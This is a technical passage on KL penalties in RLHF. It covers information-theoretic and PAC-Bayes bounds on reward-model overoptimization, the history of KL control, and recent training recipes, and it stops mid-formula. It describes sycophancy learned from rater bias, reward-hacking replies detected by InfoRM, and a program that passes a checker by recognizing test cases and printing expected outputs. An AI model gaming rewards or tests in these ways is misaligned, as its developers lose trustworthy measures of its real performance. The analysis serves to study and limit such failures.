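In all these results, mu_i is the average score that output i would receive over repeated draws of the scores. It can differ from the true reward because it includes any error that recurs in every draw. The bounds do not limit this error.

Suppose half of 1,000 equally good replies flatter the user, every rater adds 2 points for flattery, and each score also has normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest-scoring reply will almost certainly be a flattering one, and its score will overstate its quality by about 2.3 points. Choosing among the 500 flattering replies uses log 500, or 6.2 nats, of information about the noise. The bound limits the noise in the winning score to 0.35 points, and the actual noise is 0.30. The bound doesn't cover the 2 points added for flattery, which would remain no matter how many ratings per reply the developer averaged.

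The identity above splits the KL into two parts. Compared with picking a reply at random, choosing the top scorer has a KL of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Of these, 6.2 are information about the noise, and the other 0.7 are the shift toward flattery that happens in every redraw. The 6.2 nats add 0.3 points of error, while the 0.7 nats raise the average error from 1 point to 2. A limit on mutual information applies only to the 6.2 nats, so it doesn't restrict a policy that picks a flattering reply at random regardless of the noise. A KL budget limits the sum of both parts, which is one reason to prefer it when the main worry is a consistent flaw in the reward model.

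Which errors count as noise depends on which parts of the scoring process one imagines redrawing. Developers could sample an AI judge's verdict again, retrain the reward model from a different random starting point, or hire new raters. A quirk of one reward model stays the same if they only query it again, but may disappear if they retrain it. If more of the process is redrawn, more of the error counts as noise and sigma is larger. A taste for flattery that all available raters share remains in mu_i in all of these cases.

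### Rare failures and repeated use

The mutual information bounds hold on average over redraws of the data, so overfitting can still be severe in rare cases when the average is small. For example, a procedure that publishes an entire dataset of 1,000 random bits once in a hundred runs, and otherwise publishes nothing, has a mutual information of only 10 bits with the dataset. When it does publish the dataset, an analyst can overfit as much as they like. Feldman and Steinke list the lack of high-probability guarantees as a drawback of the approach.

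A stricter measure, max-information, avoids this problem. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing*, define it as the smallest k for which learning the output never makes any dataset more than 2^k times as probable. An approximate version allows exceptions with total probability beta. Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, compares max-information with mutual information for an event that has a one-in-a-million probability on fresh data. If the analyst chooses the event after seeing an output with 10 bits of max-information, its probability is at most about one in a thousand. If the output instead has 10 bits of mutual information, the known bound guarantees only that the probability is at most about 55%.

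Smith shows that choosing from a short list also satisfies the stronger guarantee, with k bits if the output has at most 2^k possible values. Picking the best of 1,000 replies therefore satisfies it with about 10 bits. The result doesn't cover a policy with an average KL of 10 bits, because a few density ratios can be very large even when the average is only 10 bits.

Reusing the same data is a further difficulty. For k questions fixed beforehand, the typical worst error grows like sqrt(log(k) / n), but it can grow like sqrt(k / n) when later questions depend on earlier answers. Russo and Zou prove that the information an analyst gains over a series of questions is the sum of what each answer adds, given the earlier ones. They describe an analyst who sets an information budget in advance and stops when it runs out.

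One round of feedback is enough to exploit noise in the scores. In an example from Smith, an analyst asks how well each of many features predicts a label, then builds a classifier by majority vote among those that did better than chance. The data are random, so the classifier's real accuracy is 50%. With as many queries as data points, its measured accuracy on the same data is 67%.

Adding suitable Gaussian noise to the answers slows the growth of the error to k^(1/4) / sqrt(n), ignoring constants. *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Blanc, 2024) shows that answering each query from a random part of the dataset gives a similar improvement without added noise. If each query reads one random example out of 10,000 and returns yes or no, 10,000 queries reveal at most 4 nats in total. Max-information guarantees can fail when analyses are combined. Rogers and colleagues construct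 two analyses that are each safe on fresh independent data but together reveal the whole dataset.

A KL budget can limit the information in a reply even if training queries the same reward model millions of times. If the final policy is within K nats of a reference fixed beforehand, one reply from it carries at most K nats of information about the scores on average. The policy's weights may contain far more.

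### The capacity of human feedback

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) uses mutual information to model the people who give feedback. In this model, what a person really wants becomes an internal judgement, and the judgement becomes a label. Each stage can carry only a limited amount of information, and the smaller limit, averaged over contexts, is the capacity C. Cao derives a lower bound on any learner's error and a PAC-Bayes upper bound, and both contain C.

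For the floor, suppose the person's target is equally likely to be any of M possibilities, and an answer is simply right or wrong. Then

error ≥ 1 − (C + log 2) / log M.

With 1,000 possible targets and labels that carry one bit, the error is at least 80%. The sample size does not appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot bring the error below this bound. This conclusion assumes that each example has its own freshly drawn target and that the learner gets only one feedback signal about it. If all the labels instead reflected one fixed set of values, the information could accumulate, and twenty one-bit labels could in principle identify one target among 1,000.

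For the ceiling, Cao shows that with m labels the average KL in the PAC-Bayes bound is at most

m × C + m × I(target; context) + rho + KL(average posterior || prior),

where rho limits what the model learns about the particular dataset beyond the targets themselves. The PAC-Bayes bound divides the KL by 2m before taking the square root. At one bit per label, the first term alone therefore contributes 0.59 to the gap, however many labels there are. The real KL may be much smaller, but this limit on it does not show that the gap closes as data accumulate.

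The floor and the ceiling describe the same error only under further conditions. The training data must come from the same artificial mixture of targets used for the floor. The learner's loss must also equal the true loss averaged over the possible targets given the feedback, or have a known relationship to that average. Computing that average requires knowing how people's values produce their labels. The paper is purely theoretical, and Cao lists measuring capacity as future work.

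Cao suggests that sycophancy may arise when a strong optimizer has used up the real signal and starts to fit regularities of the feedback channel. Cao assigns these regularities to the part that rho limits, which is doubtful for a bias that all raters share. The bias is the same in every dataset, so learning it adds no information about the particular sample. It belongs in the last term, the KL between the average posterior and the prior, which capacity doesn't limit.

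### Reward models with an information bottleneck

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) restricts information inside the reward model. Its model, InfoRM, compresses each reply into a noisy numerical code and computes the reward from the code alone. InfoRM is trained to predict human preferences, with a penalty on the KL between the code's distribution for each reply and a fixed normal distribution. Averaged over replies, this KL is at least the mutual information between the code and the reply, so the penalty pushes down an upper bound on how much information the code contains about the reply. This differs from the information in Russo and Zou's bound, which concerns how much a choice depends on noise in the scores.

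Miao and colleagues tuned four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with InfoRM and no KL penalty, and tuned the same models with a standard reward model and a KL penalty. For their main results, they used GPT-4 to judge the two versions' replies against each other. The table gives InfoRM's win and loss percentages on two sets of prompts; the rest were ties.

| Model | Helpfulness, wins and losses | Harmlessness, wins and losses |
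|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.4 and 9.9 | 34.9 and 28.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5 and 9.1 | 37.6 and 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1 and 14.7 | 29.7 and 37.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 63.1 and 12.1 | 25.1 and 27.3 |

InfoRM was far ahead on helpfulness, but on harmlessness it was slightly ahead for two models and behind for the other two. Miao and colleagues also found that replies GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking had codes far from those of the supervised model's replies. After they added a penalty on that distance, Qwen2.5-7B won 33.9% of harmlessness comparisons and lost 27.1%.

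These experiments show that a compressed code can help a reward model and make some exploits easier to spot, but they do not test how much noise a policy can exploit for each nat of information. The compression favours features that help to predict the raters' preferences. If raters reliably prefer flattery, then flattery is one of those features, and the compression will tend to keep it in the code.

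## How did the KL penalty get from control theory to language models?

Control theorists adopted the KL penalty because it made hard planning problems easier to solve. About a decade later, researchers began using it to protect against a flawed reward. By then the reference was a model trained on data rather than the natural motion of a physical system.

### KL as the cost of control

Control theory is the study of how to steer a system, such as a robot arm, at the lowest total cost while noise disturbs its motion. The value of a state is the lowest expected cost from that state on. The standard tool is the Bellman equation, which sets this value equal to the cost of the best next action plus the expected value of the state that follows. The equation is hard to solve because it contains a minimum over actions at every state.

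In *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, Kappen (2008, first published in 2005) found a class of continuous problems that avoids this difficulty. In these problems, the controller pushes the system and incurs a penalty that grows with the square of the push. The penalty must also be smaller in directions where the noise is stronger. Under these conditions, writing the value as the logarithm of another function makes the equation linear. One can then estimate the solution by simulating the system without control.

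Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), obtained a similar result for systems with a finite number of states, using a KL divergence as the cost of control. The system has passive dynamics, which are the transition probabilities p that apply when nobody intervenes. The controller can replace them with any other probabilities u, as long as impossible transitions stay impossible. A step from state i costs q(i) + KL(u || p), where q(i) is the cost of being in that state. The Bellman equation is then

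v(i) = q(i) + min over u of ( KL(u || p) + E_u[v(next state)] ).

By the Donsker-Varadhan formula, with −v as the function f, the minimum equals −log E_p[exp(−v)]. Substituting z = exp(−v) gives

z(i) = exp(−q(i)) × E_p[z(next state)].

The equation no longer contains a minimum and is linear in z. The best u is proportional to p × z, so the controller shifts the passive dynamics toward states with a low remaining cost.

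Suppose a robot can be at one of three positions in a corridor: far, near and dock. Left alone, it moves from far to near with probability one half and otherwise stays where it is. From near, it reaches the dock with probability one half and otherwise drifts back to far. Each step that starts outside the dock costs log 2, or 0.69, so exp(−q) is one half. The dock costs nothing, so z(dock) = 1. The equations are

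z(far) = ½ × ( ½ z(far) + ½ z(near) )

z(near) = ½ × ( ½ z(far) + ½ ).

The solution is z(far) = 1/11 and z(near) = 3/11, which gives values of 2.40 and 1.30. Under the best controller, the chance of moving from far to near rises to 3/4, and the chance of moving from near to the dock rises to 11/12. Starting from far, the average cost is 4.16 if the robot is left alone and 2.40 under the best controller, which still leaves some of the motion to chance. Forcing both moves costs 2.77, because each forced move adds 0.69 nats of KL.

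*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) gives a one-step example with a fair coin, where heads costs 1 and tails costs 0. The best controller biases the coin to land heads 27% of the time. Tuning a chatbot with two possible replies, a reward difference of 1 and a beta of 1 gives the same result. Todorov also shows that Kappen's quadratic cost is a KL divergence, because over a short time the KL between the pushed and unpushed motion is proportional to the square of the push.

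Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, wrote the cost of a whole trajectory in this way and called such problems "KL control". The best controller's distribution over trajectories is the passive one, reweighted by exp(−total state cost). This is the tilted distribution that solves the RLHF problem if the trajectory is a text, the passive dynamics are a pretrained model and the cost is −reward / beta. The theory assumes that the controller can set any transition probabilities, which fits language models better than machines, because a language model directly outputs the probabilities of the next token, while a motor can't give a robot arm arbitrary transition probabilities.

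This early work assumes the costs are correct and uses the KL term to make the problem tractable. Todorov used the method to approximate shortest paths among 190,914 internet routers about five times faster than dynamic programming, the usual approach.

### Keeping each update reliable

Reinforcement learning researchers used KL to keep a policy close to the data it was learning from. In *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, Peters, Mülling and Altun (2010) argue that policy updates often lose information, which leads to "premature convergence and implausible solutions". Their method limits the KL between the states and actions the new policy would produce and those already observed. Their follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Information Loss* (2011), also reports a "Bayesian bound motivation" for the approach.

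Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, derived a limit on updates from a bound on performance. Data from the old policy can show how much better or worse each action is than that policy's average, a difference called the advantage. The data don't directly show which states a new policy would visit. The surrogate is an estimate of the new policy's performance that assumes the old policy's pattern of visits. Schulman and colleagues prove that

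performance(new) ≥ surrogate(new) − C × max over states of KL(old || new),

where C = 4 × epsilon × gamma / (1 − gamma)². Epsilon is the largest advantage in absolute value, and gamma is a number below 1 that discounts future reward. For the old policy the two sides are equal, so an update that raises the right side also raises real performance.

With a gamma of 0.99 and an epsilon of 1, C is 39,600. The surrogate can gain at most 100, so the bound can't guarantee improvement from any update with a maximum KL above 0.0025 nats. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical C would make the steps very small. They instead set a fixed limit, called a trust region, on the KL averaged over states, and describe the averaging as a heuristic. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later gave a worst-case guarantee for limits on the average KL. Both results concern changes in performance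 on a given reward, not how well that reward matches what the designers want.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO, which early RLHF researchers adopted. Its main version limits each update by clipping the density ratio between the new policy and the previous one. Another version uses a KL penalty with coefficient beta, which is halved when the KL is below two thirds of a target and doubled when the KL is above one and a half times the target. Clipping worked better in the original experiments. Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, show that a KL penalty whose coefficient varies from sample to sample reproduces the gradient of the clipped objective exactly.

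A trust region moves with the policy, so it limits the length of each step but not the total distance from the start. RLHF with PPO therefore usually uses both a clip, which keeps each update close to the previous policy, and a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the reference throughout the run.

### KL as the price of deciding

Ortega and Braun gave the KL term an economic meaning. In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), they consider a decision-maker who can't search without limit for the best action and must weigh an action's utility against the resources needed to find it. They derive this trade-off from thermodynamics, on the grounds that every real decision-maker is a physical system. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) explains that their theory measures these resources by the KL divergence from a prior distribution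 over actions. The decision-maker maximizes expected utility when the KL term has no weight, and acts on the prior when the weight is very large.

In this theory, nats are a scarce resource, as in a budget, because the decision-maker's own effort is limited. The utility function is correct. The theory therefore gives developers with plenty of computing power no reason to restrain a policy.

### A trained model as the reference

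Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, gave such a reason. They trained a neural network to predict the next note in a melody, then used reinforcement learning to make its tunes follow rules of music theory. They did the same for strings of characters that describe molecules. The objective was

E_policy[reward] / c − KL(policy || trained network),

which is the RLHF objective divided by beta, with c in the role of beta. Earlier algorithms with a similar derivation had used the previous policy or a uniform distribution as the prior. Jaques and colleagues used a fixed network that contained what the data had taught it.

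Jaques and colleagues used the KL penalty partly because they distrusted the reward. They write that hand-crafted rewards often "cannot be fully trusted", and that data can also be biased or insufficient. The trained network alone produced wandering melodies, and no list of rules fully captures what makes a tune pleasant. Their method combines the network and the rules "without relying on either as a perfect metric of task success". They also wanted varied output. If only the log-probability under the trained network is added to the reward, the optimal policy is deterministic. The full KL penalty also includes the policy's entropy, which favours variety.

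Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used the penalty to fine-tune a pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with a reward model fitted to human choices. They write that the term acts as an entropy bonus and stops the policy from "moving too far from the range where r is valid", where r is the reward model. They also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic in tasks where people judged only the style of a continuation.

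Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same beta but different random seeds could end at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and adjusted beta during training:

error = (current KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

new beta = old beta × (1 + 0.1 × error).

If the target is 10 nats and the current KL is 11, beta rises by 1%. If the current KL is 15, the error is capped and beta rises by 2%, the maximum per update. At that rate, beta doubles in 35 updates. Ziegler and colleagues set targets of 10 nats when training for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description. The continuations were 24 tokens long, so the targets were about 0.42 and 0.25 nats per token. Such a target is close to a KL budget, but the controller also lowers beta when the KL is too small, which pushes the policy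 to use the whole amount.

Ziegler and colleagues also tried to keep the reward model valid by collecting new comparisons from the current policy and retraining on them. In the summarization tasks, where they did this with a fixed beta, the policies learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Raters preferred the results to human-written summaries, possibly because copied text is quick to check for accuracy. The researchers describe this as a mismatch between the quality they wanted and what the raters evaluated.

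*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two purposes for its KL term. The term encourages exploration and keeps the policy from collapsing to a single mode, and it prevents outputs "too different from those that the reward model has seen during training". In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, with a KL penalty at each token "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model".

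InstructGPT's training also included a term that rewarded the policy for assigning high probability to pretraining text, because the model had become worse at some public language benchmarks. Raising the average log of that probability lowers KL(pretraining text || policy) by the same amount. The arguments are in the opposite order from those in the KL penalty, so the extra term heavily penalizes a policy for making ordinary text very unlikely.

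None of these researchers justified the penalty with a generalization bound. Jaques and colleagues derived their objective from KL control, and the later teams adopted it for practical reasons. Their worry about unfamiliar outputs matches a limit of PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply only to new examples from the same distribution as the training data. But that worry doesn't determine how many nats of movement are safe.

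### The objective as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the usual account of the penalty misses its main role, which is to keep the model's distribution from collapsing. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text or texts. This would be undesirable even if the proxy reward had no error, because a model that always tells the single best joke is no longer a good model of jokes.

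In the Bayesian reading, the reference is the prior, exp(reward / beta) is the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. Maximizing the RLHF objective is the same as minimizing KL(policy || tilted), the policy's divergence from the posterior, by the identity that proves the Donsker-Varadhan formula. Statisticians call this variational inference.

The reading separates choosing a target distribution from sampling from it. Suppose developers want a chatbot that never swears but is otherwise unchanged. Their target is the reference distribution restricted to texts without swear words. They can train a model to approximate this target, or draw replies from the reference and discard any that contain a swear word. If the resulting system behaves badly, either the target was wrong or the system doesn't match it, and the two problems have different remedies.

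Treating the reward as evidence in a Bayesian update doesn't make it more accurate. The chatbot that flatters nine times in ten is the exact posterior for a reward model that is wrong. Korbak and colleagues take the reward as given, though they acknowledge that it is always a proxy. Developers also choose the strength of the evidence by setting beta, whereas in ordinary Bayesian inference it comes from a model of how the data arose. Korbak and colleagues say that their perspective offers limited guidance on such settings.

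### Rewards from automatic checkers

Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives a modest reason for the penalty, which is that the starting model "has a style that you would like to stay close to". The case for the penalty is weaker when a program supplies the reward, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. In his lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, which covers work up to 2026, Lambert says that developers who keep the penalty now mostly use a small, fixed beta instead of a controller, and that many recipes for training reasoning models with automatic checkers have no KL term.

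| Recipe | KL penalty | Reason or finding that Lambert reports |
|---|---|---|
| Open-instruct, open training software | Fixed beta of 0.05; zero in a published run of OLMo-2-7B | In the run, reward climbed while the KL rose and then wandered |
| GLM-5 | Removed | "to accelerate RL improvement" |
| Kimi K2 to K3 | None, and no reference policy | None given |
| TMax, for agents that use a computer terminal | Zero in the final recipe | A small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered reward |

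Lambert helped develop TMax and reports its results first-hand. His general explanation is that checkable rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models. This is plausible for mathematical answers, since wrong ones rarely pass the check. The protection is weaker when the checker is incomplete. For example, a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected outputs earns full reward even though it doesn't work on other inputs.

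Removing the penalty doesn't necessarily make the KL large. Lambert cites a 2026 study by Shenfeld and colleagues, which found that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tends to reach solutions closer in KL to the original policy than other solutions that score equally well. This may help preserve earlier skills, but it doesn't put an upper limit on the KL.

Agent training has a more pressing source of instability. An agent may take more than 20 turns to complete a task, and the software that generates its actions can assign them slightly different probabilities than the training software does. Parts of a long trajectory may also come from an older version of the policy. In TMax, instability grew beyond 10 turns and was absent below 5. Developers therefore limit the gap between the policy being trained and the one that generated the data, as trust-region methods did.

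PPO's clip restrains each update using density ratios, which can be misleading for rare tokens. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the ratio is 10, although less than a thousandth of the probability has moved. A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 has a ratio of only 1.2 but moves a tenth of the probability. A 2026 method called DPPO instead estimates how much probability has moved and ignores tokens where the change is too large. GLM-5 and Kimi also exclude some tokens from updates, using their own rules. These methods keep training stable, but none of them limits how far the final policy can move from the starting model. In a recipe with no reference policy, developers have no KL from the starting model to monitor unless they compute it separately.

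## Is the KL in PAC-Bayes the same quantity as the KL in RLHF?

The two are generally different quantities. The KL in a PAC-Bayes bound compares two distributions over hypotheses, such as spam filters or settings of a network's weights, while the KL in RLHF compares two distributions over replies to a prompt. They are easy to confuse because both measure departure from a distribution fixed in advance, and in both settings the best trade-off is a tilted distribution. This makes it easy to apply a guarantee for one to the other by mistake.

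| | KL in a PAC-Bayes bound | KL in RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Distributions compared | Posterior and prior over hypotheses | New policy and reference policy over replies |
| What is random | The draw of n examples | The draw of a reply |
| Divisor | n, up to a constant | None |
| What a small value guarantees | Average loss on fresh examples is not much above average loss on the sample | Average proxy error is not much above the reference's, if the error has light tails |

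The hypotheses can be many kinds of object. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a bound with a prior and posterior over whole policies. *VRM* (2026) bounds how often a reward model misjudges a preference, and its KL concerns hidden variables inside the reward model. *PAC-Bayesian Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Fard, Pineau and Szepesvári, 2012) uses distributions over value functions, which estimate future reward from each state.

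Their experiments also show how the two KLs differ when the prior is bad. They took a prior from one version of a task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, then changed the task. When the only change was that the car accelerated harder, the PAC-Bayes bound was lowest with full reliance on the prior, which cut the error from 2.35 to 1.03. When the reward changed, ordinary Bayesian inference with the same prior had an error of 2.38, while minimizing the PAC-Bayes bound led the learner to ignore most of the prior and gave an error of 0.07. In RLHF with a fixed beta, the pull toward the reference does not weaken as the number of comparisons grows.

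### Output KL and parameter KL

A policy can be viewed as a mixture of deterministic rules, each of which assigns one reply to every prompt. To answer a prompt x, draw a rule h from a distribution Q and return h(x). *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees* (2022) proves that every policy has this form. If Q gives the new policy and P gives the reference, the reply to x is a function of the rule, so by the data-processing inequality

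KL(policy || reference) on any prompt ≤ KL(Q || P).

A small PAC-Bayes KL therefore guarantees a small output KL, but not the reverse. Suppose the chatbot, which flatters half the time before tuning and nine times in ten afterward, faces 1,000 different prompts. The output KL is 0.37 nats on each prompt. If P contains only two rules, "always flatter" and "always be candid", then Q can give them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and KL(Q || P) is also 0.37 nats. If P instead chooses the reply to each prompt independently, every Q that reproduces the tuned policy has a KL of at least 368 nats. The reference and tuned policies are the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from the replies which figure applies.

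The larger figure, the PAC-Bayes KL, is a sum over prompts, whereas the KL in RLHF is usually an average. *PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Contextual Bandits* (Seldin, Auer and colleagues, 2011) derives a bound with such a sum. With N situations, its main complexity term is N times the mutual information between situations and actions. If the policy ignores the situation, this term is zero and the bound's dependence on N becomes logarithmic. For neural networks, the gap between the two KLs can be infinite, because a point mass on one setting of the weights has an infinite PAC-Bayes KL even if the network's replies are only a few nats from the reference's.

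### The cost of ten nats

With 10,000 examples and a delta of 0.05, a PAC-Bayes KL of 10 nats allows a gap of

sqrt( (10 + 8.3) / 20,000 ) = 0.03.

Suppose a policy is 10 nats from its reference and the proxy error lies between 0 and 1. The error is then sub-Gaussian with sigma = 1/2, and the standard bound on its increase is sigma × sqrt(2 × 10), or about 2.2. The error can't rise by more than 1, so the bound is vacuous, as it is for any KL of 2 nats or more. A tighter bound would not help much, because 10 nats are enough for the policy to always show a behaviour that the reference shows once in 22,000 replies.

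The two formulas differ mainly in the divisor. For an error between 0 and 1, the policy bound is sqrt(KL / 2), while the PAC-Bayes bound is sqrt((KL + 8.3) / (2 × 10,000)). To get a limit of 0.03 from the policy bound, developers would have to keep the policy within 0.002 nats of the reference. Using more prompts, comparisons or training steps doesn't change this figure.

### A case where the two coincide

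Suppose n raters are drawn independently from a population, and each gives every possible reply to one prompt a score between 0 and 1. The proxy reward of a reply is the mean of its n scores. Its population score is the mean it would receive if everyone in the population rated it. The developers fix the reference policy before they recruit the raters.

Treat each reply as a hypothesis, each rater as an example, and 1 minus the rater's score as the loss. A distribution over hypotheses is now a distribution over replies, so the prior is the reference and the posterior is the tuned policy. By the PAC-Bayes theorem, with probability at least 1 − delta over the draw of raters, every policy satisfies

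E_policy[proxy reward] − E_policy[population score] ≤ sqrt( ( KL(policy || reference) + log(2 sqrt(n) / delta) ) / (2n) ).

The KL in this bound is the same quantity as the KL in RLHF. With a budget of 10 nats and a delta of 0.05, the proxy can exceed the population score by at most 0.28 with 100 raters, 0.09 with 1,000, and 0.03 with 10,000. The theorem requires independence only between raters, so one rater's scores for different replies can be correlated in any way. The argument also covers many prompts if every rater scores every reply to every prompt. The hypothesis is then a prompt-reply pair, and the KL is averaged over prompts.

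In this setting the KL penalty also has a precise justification. Catoni's linear bound, with lambda equal to 1 / beta, becomes

E_policy[population score] ≥ E_policy[proxy reward] − beta × KL(policy || reference) − beta × log(1/delta) − 1 / (8 n × beta)

for any beta fixed in advance. The first two terms on the right are the RLHF objective, and the others don't depend on the policy. Training therefore maximizes a guaranteed lower bound on the population score. For 10 nats, the best beta is about 0.01 with 100 raters and 0.001 with 10,000, so the penalty should weaken as raters are added.

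Image classification offers a similar case. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studies classifiers built from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A user writes a short description of each class, and the classifier picks the description that best fits an image. The hypothesis is a set of descriptions, the prior is a language model, and every labelled image can be used to score every candidate set. The posterior puts all its weight on the chosen descriptions, so the KL is minus the log of their probability under the language model.

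One of their search methods adds a token at a time, choosing the one that maximizes

−(training error) + beta × log-probability under the language model,

which has the form of a reward minus a KL penalty. Their bounds guarantee an error of at most 6.3% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and 31.9% on the much harder ImageNet, where the bound is within 6% of the measured test error. If developers used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write such descriptions, with accuracy on the labelled images as the reward, the policy's KL would be a PAC-Bayes KL.

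Like any PAC-Bayes prior, the reference may be learned from separate data. In the construction with raters, developers could train it on earlier ratings, as long as they recruit new raters for the proxy.

### What changes in real RLHF

In RLHF, the policy usually trains against one learned reward model. However often developers query it, this is like having a single rater score everything. The many human comparisons used to train the reward model help by making it more accurate, and a PAC-Bayes bound on that accuracy contains a KL between distributions over reward models.

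People also label only a tiny fraction of the possible replies. Seldin and colleagues point out that supervised learners can test every hypothesis on every example, whereas the reward for one action can't be used to evaluate another. The score for a reply unlike any that people compared is an extrapolation.

Finally, the construction compares the proxy only with the population score, which includes any preference for flattery that all raters share. The bound would limit the true proxy error only if the population score were the true reward.

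### Learning from logged rewards

Research on off-policy learning deals with the missing labels rigorously, without a reward model. Suppose a website recommends one item to each visitor and records the visitor's context, the item, the site's probability of choosing it, and whether the visitor clicked. To train a new policy from this log, the operators can multiply each recorded reward by the density ratio between the new policy and the old one, called the logging policy. The average is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's reward, but an action the logging policy rarely took can receive a very large weight.

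London and Sandler (2018), in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, limit the importance weights by replacing logging probabilities below a threshold tau with tau. They treat a policy as a distribution over deterministic rules and prove a PAC-Bayes bound. The logging policy can serve as the prior, even though it generates the data, because it is fixed beforehand. The reference policy can therefore be treated as the prior, but the KL still compares distributions over rules.

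In their main model, the prior is a normal distribution centred on the logging policy's parameters, mu_0, and the posterior is another centred on the learned parameters, mu. With d parameters and standard deviations sigma_0 and sigma, where sigma is no larger than sigma_0,

KL(Q || P) ≤ |mu − mu_0|² / (2 × sigma_0²) + d × log(sigma_0 / sigma).

This suggests penalizing the squared distance from the logging parameters. In simulated logs from two image datasets, this penalty worked better than the usual one, which pulls parameters toward zero, whenever the logging policy was better than random choice. London and Sandler also show that for a common class of policies, a small distance between parameters limits the output KL from the logging policy to the new one, an inequality in the same direction as the data-processing inequality.

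The guarantee is much looser when only one action's reward is seen per visitor. With 10,000 logged examples, a KL of 10 nats, a delta of 0.05, a tau of 0.1 and an estimated average reward of one half, the extra terms in their bound add up to 0.69. In ordinary supervised learning, the same KL and sample size gave 0.03.

Limiting the weights can also keep a learner stuck at the logging policy. Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Smoothing for Off-Policy Learning*, give an example with 100 actions, where action 1 has an average reward of 0.1 and action 50 has an average reward of 0.051. The logging policy takes action 50 in 95% of cases and otherwise chooses evenly among the others, so action 1 needs a weight of 1,980. With weights capped at 100, action 1's estimated reward is about 0.005, and a learner that chooses a single action stays with action 50. Aouali and colleagues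 instead raise the logging probability to a power between 0 and 1, which shrinks the weights smoothly.

Their bound has separate terms for the KL between distributions over rules and for the size of the weights. They describe the logging policy as a natural prior but not a required one. A policy can therefore be close to the prior and still have large density ratios relative to the logging policy, or be far from the prior and have small ones. If the logging policy picks uniformly among A actions and the full weights are used, the number of examples needed grows roughly like (|mu_opt − mu_0|² + A²)², where mu_opt is the centre of the best policy and mu_0 is now the centre of the prior. This is workable for choosing among a hundred items. If each possible text counts as an action, A is enormous, which is one reason RLHF developers rely on a reward model to generalize from labelled replies to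 unlabelled ones.

### From reward model to policy in two steps

With a learned reward model, a valid argument for a limit on proxy error needs two steps:

1. A generalization bound shows that the reward model is accurate on average for fresh replies from the reference policy. If this is a PAC-Bayes bound, the KL compares distributions over reward models, and the divisor is the number of independent labelled examples.
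2. A change of measure converts the average error on the reference's replies into a limit on the average error for the new policy's replies. The policy's KL, or another measure of divergence, enters here, and no sample size divides it.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a version of the generalization bound. If rewards are bounded and the set of reward models is suitably restricted, the fitted model's loss approaches that of the best model in the set as the number of comparisons grows. The best model's loss can still be high if no model in the set represents what people want.

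The change of measure is necessary because a reward model with low error on its data distribution can still lead to a very poor policy, as *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves. The main cause is the shift in distribution during policy optimization. A low enough error does rule out a bad result, but how low it must be depends on the data distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the difference in a reward model's accuracy between the data distribution and the optimized policy's distribution the "reward-model generalization gap".

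Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put the different divergences into one bound. They compare the training objective, as measured on n prompts with m sampled replies each, with the value it would have under the true reward, an exact KL penalty and unlimited data. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and Q and P are distributions over the policy's parameters. The difference has three sources:

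| Source of error | Divergence that matters | Effect of more prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of prompts and replies | KL of Q from P | Shrinks |
| Inaccurate reward model | Chi-squared coverage factor | None |
| Clipping in the KL penalty | Policy KL, with extreme log ratios cut off | None |

For the sampling error, the limit is

(1 + 2 × beta × tau) × sqrt( ( KL(Q || P) + log(8/delta) ) / (2n) ) × ( 1 + 1 / sqrt(m) ),

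where tau is now the largest log ratio that the penalty counts. If developers pick the best of 20 checkpoints that they trained without using these prompts, KL(Q || P) is log 20, or 3 nats. With 10,000 prompts, four replies to each, a beta of 0.05, a tau of 10 and a delta of 0.05, the sampling error is at most 0.06.

The limit on the reward model's contribution is

C × sqrt(L),

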